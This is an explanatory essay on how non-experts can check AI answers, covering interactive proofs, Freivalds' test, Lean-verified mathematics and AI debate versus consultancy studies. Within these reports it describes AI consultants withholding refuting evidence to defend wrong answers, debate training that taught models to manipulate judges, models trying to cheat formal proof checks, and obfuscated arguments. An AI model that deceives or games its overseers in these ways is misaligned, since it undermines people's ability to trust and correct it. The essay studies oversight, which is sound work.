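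Anthropic suggests that users may think finished-looking work doesn't need checking. Accuracy may also matter less for some of this work, such as web page design, and users may test a program by running it, which the chat wouldn't show. A tenant who asks for a letter to her landlord can't test it that way. The letter may look ready to send even if it concedes that she owes the rent increase.

Many people check AI answers outside the chat. Respondents quoted in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (2026) describe searching Google, comparing other websites, or opening the links the AI supplied. One objected that "having to check the results seems to defeat the purpose of AI". Many others wanted to know more about checking, including exactly what to do.

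## Checks that do not depend on clever questions

People who cross-examine an AI by intuition have to think up their own questions, and Recchia and colleagues' participants lost more right answers than they gained when they did this. But some checks need no insight from the person asking. In an *interactive proof*, a weak verifier tests a far stronger prover's claims with randomly chosen questions, and a false claim passes only a known fraction of the time, however cleverly the prover replies. This is a serious objection to the argument that a non-expert's questions limit what they can verify.

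### Interactive proofs

Suppose a colour-blind man holds two pens that look identical to him, and a friend tells him that one is red and the other green. The man puts them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, brings them out and asks, "Did I swap them?" A friend who can see the difference will always know. If the pens are the same colour, the friend can only guess, and has about a one in a thousand chance of being right ten times in a row.

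The man asks the same question every time and doesn't need to know anything about colour. He can tell a true claim from a false one because his friend can't see the coin.

Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff developed the general theory in the 1980s. The prover may have unlimited computing power, while the verifier has very little. A good interactive proof has two properties. *Completeness* means that an honest prover will very probably get the verifier to accept a true claim. *Soundness* means that no prover has more than a small chance of getting a false claim accepted. By convention, the first probability must be at least two thirds and the second at most one third, because repeating the proof can then widen the gap as much as needed.

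Questioning an AI by intuition lacks soundness, meaning that it doesn't reliably expose false claims. An AI that repeats the same mistake in every chat can pass any number of attempts to catch it in a contradiction. Consistency wouldn't help a friend who falsely tells a colorblind person that two identical pens are different colors. The colorblind person can hide the pens, decide at random whether to swap them, and ask the friend whether they were swapped. The friend can only guess, so repeating the test will almost certainly expose the false claim.

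### Freivalds' test

In 1977 Rusins Freivalds published a randomized test for checking the multiplication of two matrices, which are grids of numbers. To get one entry of the product, we multiply a row of the first matrix by a column of the second, number by number, and add up the results.

Let A have rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and let B have rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). Their product has rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). Suppose an AI instead claims the product is C, with rows (19, 22) and (43, 51), where the last entry is wrong.

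The verifier doesn't multiply A by B. They toss a coin twice to get a pair of numbers t, each 0 or 1, then multiply B by t and A by the result. They also multiply C by t. If C really is the product, the two answers must match. There are four possible draws:

| t | B × t | A × (B × t) | C × t | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| (1, 0) | (5, 7) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
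| (0, 1) | (6, 8) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| (1, 1) | (11, 15) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

So the test catches this error half the time, and it catches any wrong product at least half the time, for matrices of any size. For any wrong entry, the possible draws form pairs that differ only in the number that multiplies that entry's column. Changing that number from 0 to 1 changes the mismatch by the size of the error, so the mismatch can't be zero for both draws in a pair. If an AI tried to hide two errors by making them cancel, claiming (44, 49) for the second row, the draw (1, 1) would pass, but (1, 0) and (0, 1) would both fail.

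The AI has to commit to C before the verifier tosses the coins. If it could see a draw of (1, 0) first, it could put anything in the second column of C.

The test saves no work on a grid this small. But with 1,000 rows and columns, computing the product the ordinary way takes a billion multiplications, while one round of the test takes at most three million. Ten rounds reduce the chance of missing a wrong product to less than one in a thousand.

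When the tenant questions her chatbot, she has to guess how often her question would fail to expose a wrong answer, and how much she learns depends on that guess. Freivalds' test is proven to miss a wrong answer at most half the time.

### A verifier who makes mistakes

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) replaces the verifier of the classical theory, an algorithm that makes no mistakes, with a person who sometimes does. In the paper's main example, an AI proposes a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. This means that no speaker or room is booked for two sessions at once, and that the records show each session's speakers and room are free at that time.

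In Zhang and colleagues' model, the challenges a person can make depend on the conversation so far and on the fixed knowledge and tools they bring to the review. They can question a premise only after the AI has stated it, and asking for a calculation is useful only if they can check the result. But their guarantee holds even if the person can ask only one kind of question, provided it has a known chance of exposing a false claim.

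In an *evidence check*, an event organiser writes out every requirement that the schedule must meet before talking to the AI, then draws one at random and asks the AI for the relevant records. Suppose the requirement drawn is that a speaker, Lee, must not have overlapping sessions, and the records show Lee giving a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and sitting on a panel from 10:15. The schedule fails the check whatever the AI replies.

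All other questions, including "Are you sure?", are *clarifications*. Asking why the AI put the panel in the morning may help the organiser decide where to look next, but a convincing reply doesn't count towards accepting the schedule.

The *false-pass bound*, q, is an upper limit on the chance that a false claim passes one evidence check when the person carries it out correctly. With 20 requirements and at least one violated, q is 19/20, or 0.95. If the person carries out each check correctly with probability at least c, and we assume the worst about their mistakes, the limit rises to

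q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

The person keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each pass multiplies the score by 1/q̄, and the person rejects the claim after a single failure. To keep the chance of accepting a false claim below some limit δ, the person accepts only when the score reaches 1/δ, which is 20 for a limit of 5 percent. If time runs out first, the person rejects the claim by default, though it may still be true.

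The rule works because a false claim can't raise the score on average. It passes with probability at most q̄. If it passes, the score is multiplied by 1/q̄, and otherwise the score falls to zero. The score behaves like a gambler's money in a game that is fair at best, and a gambler who starts with £1 and can't borrow has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching £20. This limit holds even if the AI adapts its replies to everything so far, and even if the rounds affect each other.

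The probability that a claim is true depends on both its score and how often the AI makes true claims, so a score of 20 doesn't mean the claim is 95 percent likely to be true.

### How many checks it takes

For a true claim to be accepted, the AI must reply adequately in every round and the person must carry out every check correctly. Zhang and colleagues prove that the chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product of the probabilities of these steps going right across all rounds. More checks protect better against false claims but make it easier to reject a true one by accident.

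With a 5 percent limit on accepting a false claim, and an AI that always replies adequately, their formulas give:

| Check | Person is correct | Passes needed | Guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 20 requirements, one violated | 90% | 66 | 0.1% |
| One of 20 requirements, one violated | 99% | 60 | 55% |
| Freivalds' test | 90% | 6 | 53% |
| Freivalds' test | 99% | 5 | 95% |

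In the first row, q̄ is 1 − 0.9 × 0.05, or 0.955. Each pass multiplies the score by 1.047, so it takes 66 passes to reach the threshold of 20. For Freivalds' test, q̄ is 1 − 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.55. Five passes bring the score to 19.9, and the sixth brings it to 36.

Reading a list of 20 requirements twice is better than making 66 random draws from it. It takes 40 checks, and a person who is right 90 percent of the time has only a 1 percent chance of missing the violated requirement both times, if missing it once doesn't make them more likely to miss it again. Random draws are inefficient here because a single conflict affects only one item on the list. In Freivalds' test of a matrix product, by contrast, at least half of all possible draws reveal a single wrong entry. People can use the test without having Freivalds' insight themselves.

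The 53 percent figure is a minimum and probably too pessimistic. It is 0.9 to the sixth power, which is the chance of accepting a true claim if every slip makes it fail. The 5 percent limit is based on the assumption that every slip lets a false claim pass. Someone whose only mistake was to overlook mismatches would never reject a true claim. But a procedure that guarantees only about an even chance of accepting a correct answer isn't much use, and raising reliability from 90 to 99 percent helps far more than adding rounds.

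Splitting a review into small checks can still work better than doing it all at once. In an example with 20-by-20 matrices, Zhang and colleagues assume that a person multiplying them directly would be right 93.8 percent of the time, so they could accept up to 6.2 percent of false claims, above the 5 percent limit. Five rounds of Freivalds' test, with the same total effort, accept at most 3.3 percent of false claims and at least 91 percent of true ones. The comparison depends on how mentally demanding they assume each method to be. When they halved the assumed load of direct multiplication, it also met the targets for both false and true claims.

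No one has measured how reliably people carry out such checks. An average from an experiment wouldn't be enough, because the guarantee requires a level of reliability that holds at every point in the conversation, even when the AI's replies are accurate but arranged to be hard to check.

### Adding the user's own questions

An organiser who suspects that Lee is double-booked will want to ask about Lee instead of waiting for a random check to pick Lee. Zhang and colleagues allow this by having the person make a random check with a fixed probability in each round and otherwise ask whatever question seems most promising. The AI sees only the question, so it can't tell which checks are random and answer only those carefully.

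The person's own questions add nothing to the guarantee, because nobody can prove how often they would catch a false claim. If someone who is 90 percent reliable uses Freivalds' test but picks the numbers by hunch in half of the rounds, on average, they need 12 passes instead of 6, and the guaranteed chance of accepting a true claim falls from 53 to 28 percent. For a ten-session schedule with 100 requirements, Zhang and colleagues calculate that a reviewer who draws at random in a fifth of the rounds would need 1,663 passes. Even a reviewer who draws at random in every round would need 332.

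A good hunch still helps to find a fault. If the organiser asks about Lee first and sees the overlap, the review ends after one question. But if Lee is free, the organiser has learned little about the other 99 requirements.

### Simulations with an AI as the verifier

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a second AI took the person's place and could accept the first AI's answer, reject it, or challenge the weakest part of the argument. On 198 science questions from GPQA, 93.5 percent of the Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted without a change were right, compared with 51.1 percent of the rest. For a pair of Gemini models, the figures were 97.3 and 90.7 percent, a difference that could be due to chance.

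On 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a harder academic test, Haiku accepted 32 percent of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and only 25 percent of its right ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with GPT-5.5 on the same questions, accepting 37 percent of its wrong answers and 73 percent of its right ones. Haiku may have done poorly because it challenged only the claims it partly understood.

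The researchers also told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions. Haiku accepted 6 percent of the wrong answers, or 9 percent when they also told Sonnet that it was facing a smaller model.

These results show that surviving a challenge is sometimes a good sign that an answer is right. They don't test the guarantee, because Haiku made up its own challenges by intuition, as people do, and never ran a check with a known false-pass bound. The 6 and 9 percent figures also cover only two ways of lying, and soundness has to cover all of them. No people took part, so the simulations don't show how reliable a human verifier would be.

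### What the user still has to supply

The procedure starts from a precise claim. The organiser's claim allows back-to-back sessions, so a schedule that gives Lee no time to walk between two buildings has no conflicts and will pass every check, even though Lee will be late. Many questions that people ask an AI, such as which of two essays is better, can't be turned into a claim that is definitely true or false.

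Checks like the organiser's also depend on a complete list of requirements. Suppose the tenant checks the claim that she owes the increase against a list saying that the letter must predate 1 May, state the new rent and come from her landlord. However many items she draws from this list, every check would pass, because the list doesn't mention Form 4. If the chatbot that confused the two rules writes the list for her, it will probably leave out the same item. Random selection therefore doesn't solve the earlier problem of possibilities missing from a person's list.

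A housing solicitor could write the list, though, and thousands of tenants could use it without knowing why each item was there. The list is short enough that a tenant would go through all of it.

Finally, the records have to be right. If someone entered Lee's availability for the wrong day, the organiser will confirm that the schedule matches the incorrect entry.

The 5 percent limit applies only to a single review of a fixed claim. An AI whose schedule fails can revise it and try again. If it submitted 20 schedules with conflicts, and each independently had the full 5 percent chance of being accepted, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one passed. Overseers who let an AI keep trying until something passes would need a much stricter limit for each attempt.

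### Proofs that a computer has checked

Mathematics seems to avoid most of these difficulties. In a *proof assistant* such as Lean, a person or an AI writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The reader doesn't have to follow the argument or trust its author.

In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom used Lean to test AI models on 68 open conjectures, most of them posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. To guard against models that try to cheat, their checking program, Comparator, compares each submission with a trusted copy of the conjecture. It rejects proofs that prove a merely similar statement, redefine one of the conjecture's terms, or assume the result. Users then need to trust only Lean's kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment Comparator runs in.

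OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra settled five of the conjectures over repeated attempts. It disproved one that Erdős made in 1931 about sets of whole numbers, and Bloom reworked that argument in different terms while trying to understand it. Adamczewski and Bloom are confident that the proofs are correct, though they write that mathematicians have not yet properly digested them. So people can verify an answer from a stronger AI before they understand it, and without asking the AI any questions.

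But Comparator needs that trusted copy of the conjecture. An automated pipeline translated 18 of the conjectures into Lean, and Bloom, who runs the website that collects Erdős's problems, read each translation to check that it matched the original. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) explains that the kernel guarantees the Lean statement, but not that the statement faithfully expresses the conjecture people had in mind.

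### When the statement isn't the question

*Formal Conjectures* (2026) describes a public library of open problems written in Lean. It calls an unfaithful statement a *misformalization* and distinguishes three causes. The original may be clear but translated wrongly, it may leave out details, or it may not say what its author intended.

The last kind is the hardest to detect from the code. In November 2025, Harmonic's AI system Aristotle proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean. In Zulip Chat Archive's *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (2025), the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asked for someone who knew the Erdős problems to confirm that the statement was right before anyone celebrated. Bloom replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in two collections published in 1997. But a 1996 paper by Erdős and three colleagues had asked a harder version, which the proof didn't seem to address.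 According to a comment by Terence Tao, quoted in Mindplex's *Harmonic’s AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, Erdős had left out a key hypothesis, which made the problem follow from a known result.

Bloom thought Erdős might have miswritten the question in 1997. If so, the Lean code matched the published question but not the one Erdős meant to ask. Inspecting every line of the proof would not have revealed this, because the evidence was in another paper.

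Missing details cause similar trouble. Problem 741 asks about the "density" of certain sets of numbers, but "density" has several technical meanings. Adamczewski and Bloom report that an AI agent disproved the statement under one meaning and proved it under another, while it remains open under a third. The published version of problem 728 was also vague. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) reports that when Aristotle proved one reading on 4 January 2026, nobody was sure it was the intended one. A second proof two days later settled the problem.

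The largest case so far is the proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, exists as a well-defined mathematical object. OpenAI gave its Lean proof to a committee of five experts. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) describes the committee's main task as establishing "whether the theorem proved is the one announced", because a computer can check the proof itself. At first, OpenAI's formal statement was slightly too weak to show that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the submission passed them.

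In an earlier statement, Douglas and colleagues described comparing the code's definitions with the standard ones in physics and mathematics. Few people could have done this work. A non-expert could have run the kernel on the original theorem and seen it pass, but would have had no way to know that the theorem should have been stronger.

Readers sometimes assume that a formal proof covers more of a paper than the author claimed. OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers in October 2026, many of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), as quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026), counts 290 theorems with such code. In about 38 cases, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI had never said that the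 code covered the main results, but a reader who heard that the paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume that it did.

### Reading the statement back

One way to check a formal statement is to translate it back into ordinary language. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, one model turned each Lean statement into literal mathematical English, with instructions to preserve any oddities instead of repairing them. A second model compared the result with the original conjecture and listed discrepancies, such as a missing hypothesis or a changed conclusion.

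Attempts to prove a statement can also reveal that it is wrong. The maintainers of *Formal Conjectures* regularly run AI systems on their library, and a run may solve a problem or show that its statement needs revising. An unexpectedly easy proof is a reason to reread the question. Buzzard had noticed that the proof of problem 124 was very short.

Translating a claim back into plain language helps most when the user is the authority on what it should mean. The organiser doesn't need to know Lean to read "a speaker may have two sessions with no gap between them" and object that Lee has to cross the campus. The tenant is in a weaker position because she doesn't know that the kind of notice matters. If she read "the increase stands if the landlord gave notice before 1 May", she would probably agree that this was what she meant to ask.

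## Using a second AI to raise the questions

The tenant doesn't know that the kind of notice matters. If she shows the first chatbot's answer to a second chatbot and tells it to argue the opposite, it may point out that an ordinary letter is not a Form 4. She then doesn't have to think of the decisive question herself, but she still has to choose between two chatbots that are both better at housing law than she is.

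### Choosing between experts who disagree

The philosopher Alvin Goldman studied this problem before language models existed. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice can have good reasons to trust one expert over another while remaining a novice, and lists five kinds of evidence that might help:

1. the arguments each expert gives for their own view and against the other's
2. how many other experts agree with each
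3. what people qualified to assess the two experts think of them, including any credentials
4. signs that one of them has an interest in the answer or a bias
5. their track records

Arguments are hard for novices to use because they contain many *esoteric* statements, which only experts can judge. But a novice can still see whether each expert answers the other's objections. If one answers them all and the other doesn't, Goldman takes this as some evidence that the first knows more. Quick, fluent replies are weaker evidence, since people can learn to sound well informed.

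Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can judge now. For example, few people in 2001 could work out whether there would be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there that day will be able to see whether there is one.

Most of this evidence doesn't help when the two experts are copies of one AI model. They have the same credentials and track record, and if developers reward both for winning, they have the same reason to mislead. Extra copies that take one side add little evidence, because they would probably make the same mistakes. Only the arguments differ. Goldman treats a better performance in argument as a sign of greater expertise, but two copies are equally expert, so the one that argues better may simply have the easier answer to defend.

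*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* questions whether judging experts' reliability gives novices better justified beliefs. When the two experts are copies of one model, the novice has little choice but to assess the dispute itself, which the paper describes as extremely unpromising.

### How debate and consultancy work

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018 as a way to train AI systems. Two equally capable AIs argue for opposing answers, and a less informed judge picks the winner. If it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, an AI that learns to win debates should learn to tell the truth.

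Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this idea using people as well as AIs as debaters. The questions were about science fiction stories that the debaters could read and the judge could not. A debate went as follows:

1. The judge read a question and two possible answers, and said how likely each seemed.
2. Two debaters, each randomly assigned one of the answers, wrote opening statements without seeing each other's.
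3. The judge commented or asked questions, and the debaters replied in turn. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine.
4. After each round, the judge updated the probabilities and either stopped or accepted a small penalty to continue.

The study compared debate with consultancy, in which a single expert defends an assigned answer that is correct half the time. The consultant could write twice as much per round as a debater, and the judge could ask anything and decide when to stop.

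In consultancy, the judge has to think of any question that would expose a wrong answer. In debate, the opponent raises most of these questions, because it has access to the story and is trying to make the other side lose.

### What a single adviser could hide

Most of the participants in Michael and colleagues' study were undergraduates from New York University's debate team. Judges chose the right answer in 84 percent of human debates and 74 percent of human consultancies. Consultancies also took longer, averaging 4.0 rounds compared with 2.7 for debates, and revealed more of the story, 5.8 percent compared with 3.5 percent.

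The researchers scored judges by log₂(p) − 0.05t, where p is the final probability the judge gave the right answer and t is the number of times the judge chose to continue. A judge who stayed at 50 percent and stopped immediately would score −1. The average score was −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies, so by this measure judges would have done better to stop immediately at 50 percent than to question a human consultant. Part of the shortfall came from the penalty for extra rounds. Confident mistakes also lowered scores sharply, since a judge who gave the right answer only a 5 percent chance lost more than four points.

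Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40 percent of the time. In 52 percent of the consultancies the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get a key piece of evidence from the consultant.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, found the same problem with AI consultants. They had GPT-4-Turbo write 16 versions of each argument and had another copy pick the most persuasive. Human judges were right 60 percent of the time without help, 78 percent after consultancy and 88 percent after debate. The researchers read the consultancies that judges had got wrong and found missing evidence in 74 percent of them. The consultants had quoted passages that seemed to support the wrong answer and avoided the ones that refuted it.

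These judges asked for contrary evidence but often didn't get it, and then couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding something or had nothing to hide. Sharper questions might have helped, and Michael and colleagues describe cases where careful questioning brought out the right passage. But a dishonest consultant can answer even a good question with a misleading quotation. An opponent can quote the missing passage without having to ask for it.

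Khan and colleagues also compared judges who only read a finished debate with judges who could question the debaters after each round. The two groups were equally accurate, which surprised the researchers, since the second group could steer the debate towards whatever they were unsure about. So on this task, the judges' questions did not limit accuracy once an informed opponent was present. The quality of the debaters mattered more. In 67 percent of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

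### Where debate stopped helping

Debate did not help judges when Michael and colleagues tested it in 2023 with a weaker AI, GPT-4. Judges were right in 78 percent of debates and 80 percent of consultancies, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 quoted little and often repeated itself. It was also bad at arguing for wrong answers. In consultancies, judges were right 87 percent of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74 percent when it defended the right one.

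In both experiments, the debaters had a text that the judge couldn't see, and software verified their quotations from it. Khan and colleagues warn that without verified quotations, a debater could invent a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. A stronger AI's advantage is often instead that it reasons better than the user about facts they both have.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested both kinds of advantage, using weaker AI models as judges in place of people. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task. But when no text was hidden from the judges, as in mathematics, logic and science questions, they did about as well answering alone as with debate. GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 were the judges that best represented a weaker overseer. GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, and any gain for Gemini Pro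 1.0 was too small to be sure of. The weakest judge did worse with debate than without it.

Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that consultancy with assigned answers is an easy baseline to beat. When the consultant instead defended the answer it would have given anyway, judges were about equally likely to believe it whether it was right or wrong. If a second AI argued against that answer, judges noticed errors much more often but also rejected more right answers, so overall accuracy was roughly the same on tasks without a hidden text. Kenton and colleagues think that noticing the AI's errors may matter most for training.

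### Human judges since 2025

Two later studies asked people what they believed before and after hearing from the AIs, and neither used a hidden story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) covered claims about COVID-19. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) covered ten scientific and technological topics that most people know little about, such as mirror life. In the second study, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated, and about half of the judges started with a false belief about the topic.

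| Share of correct judgements | Before consultancy | After consultancy | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims | 61.4% | 60.0% | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| Scientific topics | 51.3% | 48.8% | 41.3% | 57.6% |

In the COVID-19 study, consultancy did the most harm to people with mainstream beliefs, whose accuracy fell from 63.4 to 55.9 percent. After debate, accuracy among people with mainstream beliefs rose from 64.2 to 71.1 percent.

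A small sample weakens Carro and colleagues' result. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates, too few to show clearly that a final score of 57.6 percent is better than the 50 percent expected from guessing. The judges' improvement is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.028), but they started well below 50 percent, so much of it consisted of losing false beliefs. The nine-point gap between the final scores after debate and consultancy could also be due to chance.

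Of the judges who were at least 75 percent confident after reading a debate, 74 percent were right, compared with 61 percent of all judges who read one. Combining several people's votes raised accuracy from 43 to 63 percent, but having people discuss a debate with each other didn't help.

People can also use opposing arguments without a staged debate. Some of Recchia and colleagues' participants, for example, read a case for each answer. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested similar help on people reporting illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act, who had to choose the legal provision that applied. Some got conventional AI explanations, and others got "evaluative" assistance, which usually means setting out evidence for and against several options instead of defending one.

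When the AI was wrong, the odds of choosing the correct provision were about 11 times as high with evaluative assistance as with conventional explanations. For example, if 20 percent of people had chosen correctly with conventional explanations, about 73 percent would have done so with evaluative assistance. The margin of error is wide, from about 4 to 28 times. The figure covers only cases where the AI was wrong, so it doesn't show how many right answers people might have rejected. People had more trouble with near misses than with out-of-scope errors. The tenant's wrong reply is a near miss because it applies a neighbouring rule from the same Act.

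### Judges who can't follow either side

The people in these experiments could at least understand the arguments. In 2024, a team at New York University ran a harder test with judges who had never programmed. Each judge saw a short computer function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would produce. Either two AIs debated the answer, or the judge questioned a single AI consultant. The judges could also use a search engine to look up what the AIs told them.

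The team ran two small pilots, each with five judges, ten debates and ten consultancies. The first used GPT-4-Turbo on easy problems, and the second used Claude 3 Opus on harder ones. Claude refused to help if the instructions hinted at lying. To make the wrong side more convincing, the team gave it a false step-by-step record of the program running, written by another copy of Claude to support the wrong output.

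This didn't work well enough, and the team dropped the project in that form. The models couldn't argue competently for the wrong answer on easy problems, and both sides made too many mistakes on harder ones. Judges were so accurate with a single consultant that the experiment no longer represented the danger it was meant to study, an AI that can exploit a person's ignorance. The team therefore didn't count the result against debate, but it isn't evidence for debate either, because catching a clumsy liar doesn't show that people could catch a skilled one. By November 2026, Jones and colleagues' AI adviser could win arguments for falsehoods about as often as for truths, so a new version of the experiment might have models that are better at lying.

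The pilots don't show whether someone who lacks the basic concepts can judge a good debate. In the version of debate that Irving and colleagues proposed, the judge only has to check one small part of the argument. Suppose two AIs disagree about a program's output. They could trace the program line by line to the first point where they disagree, perhaps over whether "7 % 3" gives 1 or 2. A non-programmer may not know that the percent sign gives the remainder after division, but can look it up. The judges in the pilots rarely looked things up, opening fewer than one website on average. They could have asked both AIs what to search for, so that the AIs, which were better informed, chose that question too.

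Some disputes are harder to narrow. A dishonest debater may make an *obfuscated argument*, a long argument containing a mistake that even an equally capable opponent can't find. Michael and colleagues hope that judges will then remain uncertain instead of believing the wrong side, but the judges in their experiment were overconfident when they felt most sure. Carro and colleagues cite a 2025 proposal by Brown-Cohen and others for a form of debate intended to reduce the problem.

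### Critics that look for mistakes

A simpler use of a second AI is to have it look for flaws in an answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *FindTheFlaws*, built a set of tests for this from answers in which experts had identified the mistakes. They asked AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, to judge whether each answer or sentence was flawed and to describe the flaw. The table gives the share of flaws that the best model in each test described as the experts had, and how well other human experts did where the researchers tested them:

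| Material | Best model | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to medical exam questions | 80% | 34% |
| Sentences about surgery | 82% | 85% |
| Sentences about US contract and evidence law | 82% | 59% |
| Sentences about Lojban | 87% | 87% |
| Arguments about whether a program is correct | 77% | 60% |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for the wrong reason | 40% | 26% |

An AI model decided whether two descriptions matched. Some of the human scores come from small samples, with the medical score based on a single clinician and the surgery score on a majority of three. Disagreement among experts about what counts as the flaw may partly explain the low numbers in the last row.

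A model can sometimes tell that a solution is wrong without identifying the mistake. On hard science questions, GPT-4o recognised flawed solutions about as well as Claude Opus 4 but was worse at identifying what was wrong with them. If a second AI objects to the wrong step, a user who can't check the reasoning will look for the mistake in the wrong place. On the same questions, the best model found the first error in 69 percent of flawed solutions. When o3 could also see a correct solution, it found the first error in 79 percent, so some mistakes are easier to recognise than to find, for models as well as people.

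Overseers can also use a second model without asking it anything. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question and then measured how surprising a second model found the answer. A language model assigns a probability to each *token*, a word or piece of a word, given the text before it. Their score is

CMP = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(token))

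where T is the number of tokens in the answer, the sum runs over those tokens, and p is the second model's probability for each. For a one-token answer, the score is simply 1/p. If the first model answers that the United States entered the Second World War in 1942, and the second gives "1942" a probability of 2 percent, the score is 50. An answer the second model had given 80 percent would score 1.25.

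On multiple-choice exam questions, the second model gave a wrong answer a lower probability than a right one in 73 percent of comparisons, on average. The first model's own uncertainty was higher for the wrong answer in only 59 percent, barely better than chance, because models often give their mistakes a high probability. The second model didn't have to be stronger. In one pairing of models of about the same size from different developers, the figure rose from 50 percent using the first model's uncertainty to 90 percent using the second model's probabilities. But on trivia questions, the first model's own uncertainty was often just as informative. Gorbett and Jana tested only small open models, so the figures may differ for the chatbots people use today.

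The score can flag an answer for closer inspection, but it doesn't show what is wrong. It also requires access to the second model's probabilities, which the tenant doesn't have. She can instead ask a second chatbot the same question and compare the answers. Gorbett and Jana report that this kind of comparison detects errors better than their score does, though it takes far more computing. If the two chatbots give different answers about her rent, she has a reason to ask each why the other is wrong.

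### Mistakes that both models make

A second opinion is weaker evidence if both advisers tend to make the same mistakes. Goldman describes a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. A thousand followers are no better evidence than the guru alone, because they would agree whether the guru was right or wrong. A second adviser's agreement adds evidence only if it is more likely when the first adviser is right than when the first is wrong.

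Suppose the tenant's first chatbot is right 75 percent of the time, and a second one agrees with 90 percent of its right answers. How much the agreement is worth then depends on how often the second chatbot repeats the first one's mistakes:

| Share of the first chatbot's wrong answers that the second repeats | Chance that an answer both give is right |
|---|---|
| 90% | 75% |
| 60% | 82% |
| 25% | 92% |

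In *When experts disagree*, Coady argues that Goldman's principle about experts who aren't independent is not true in general, and that the formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The table follows from the rates of agreement alone, so it doesn't rely on that principle. But the tenant can't know those rates. Two chatbots from different companies may have learned from many of the same web pages, including some that describe the old rent rules.

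Giving the AIs opposite sides doesn't remove mistakes they share. If both copies of a model believe that any letter counts as notice, the one arguing for the tenant won't mention Form 4. It may argue that 8 percent is too high, lose, and leave her more certain that she owes the money. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Elasky and others in which debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

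Experiments with AI judges by Carro and colleagues suggest that mixing models can help. They formed panels of seven judges, told some of them something true about a topic and others something false, and had them discuss a debate. In panels of Claude Sonnet 4 copies, accuracy fell from 51 to 48 percent during the discussion, a change small enough to be chance. In panels that mixed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, it rose from 58 to 64 percent.

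On single-model panels, judges who had true information but were in the minority gave up the right answer 16.5 percent of the time. Judges in the minority with false information adopted the right answer 8.6 percent of the time. On panels that mixed models, these figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent. The judges on the mixed panels also played people of different backgrounds, so mixing models may not explain the whole difference.

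### What the user still has to do

Someone has to choose what the AIs argue about. If the tenant sets up a debate on whether 8 percent is too much for Leeds, both sides will talk about local rents, and neither will gain by mentioning Form 4. If she asks whether she owes the increase, the side arguing that she doesn't has an incentive to look for a defect in the notice. To choose the second question, she has to realise that the increase could be invalid as well as excessive, but she doesn't need to know about forms.

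Two chatbots can't see the letter in the tenant's drawer, whereas the debaters could read their stories. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters who answer real users may first have to gather information from them, much as an AI interviewer does. They warn that a debater could use this stage to push the user towards a misleading framing of the question. If the debate goes well, one side will tell the tenant to look for "Form 4" on the letter, which she can check herself.

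She also has to follow the exchange closely enough not to reward the wrong side. In Michael and colleagues' debates, judges overlooked a clear argument from the honest debater in 38 percent of the cases they got wrong, and in 25 percent they stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other. These mistakes matter more in training, where debaters can learn to exploit them. Carro and colleagues cite work by Wells and others in which debate training improved accuracy at mathematics but also taught the debaters to manipulate the AI judge.

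Mathematical guarantees don't remove this difficulty. Zhang and colleagues explain that formal analyses of debate treat the human's occasional judgements as the definition of what is correct. The proofs limit how many judgements a person has to make, but they don't cover a person who makes them badly.

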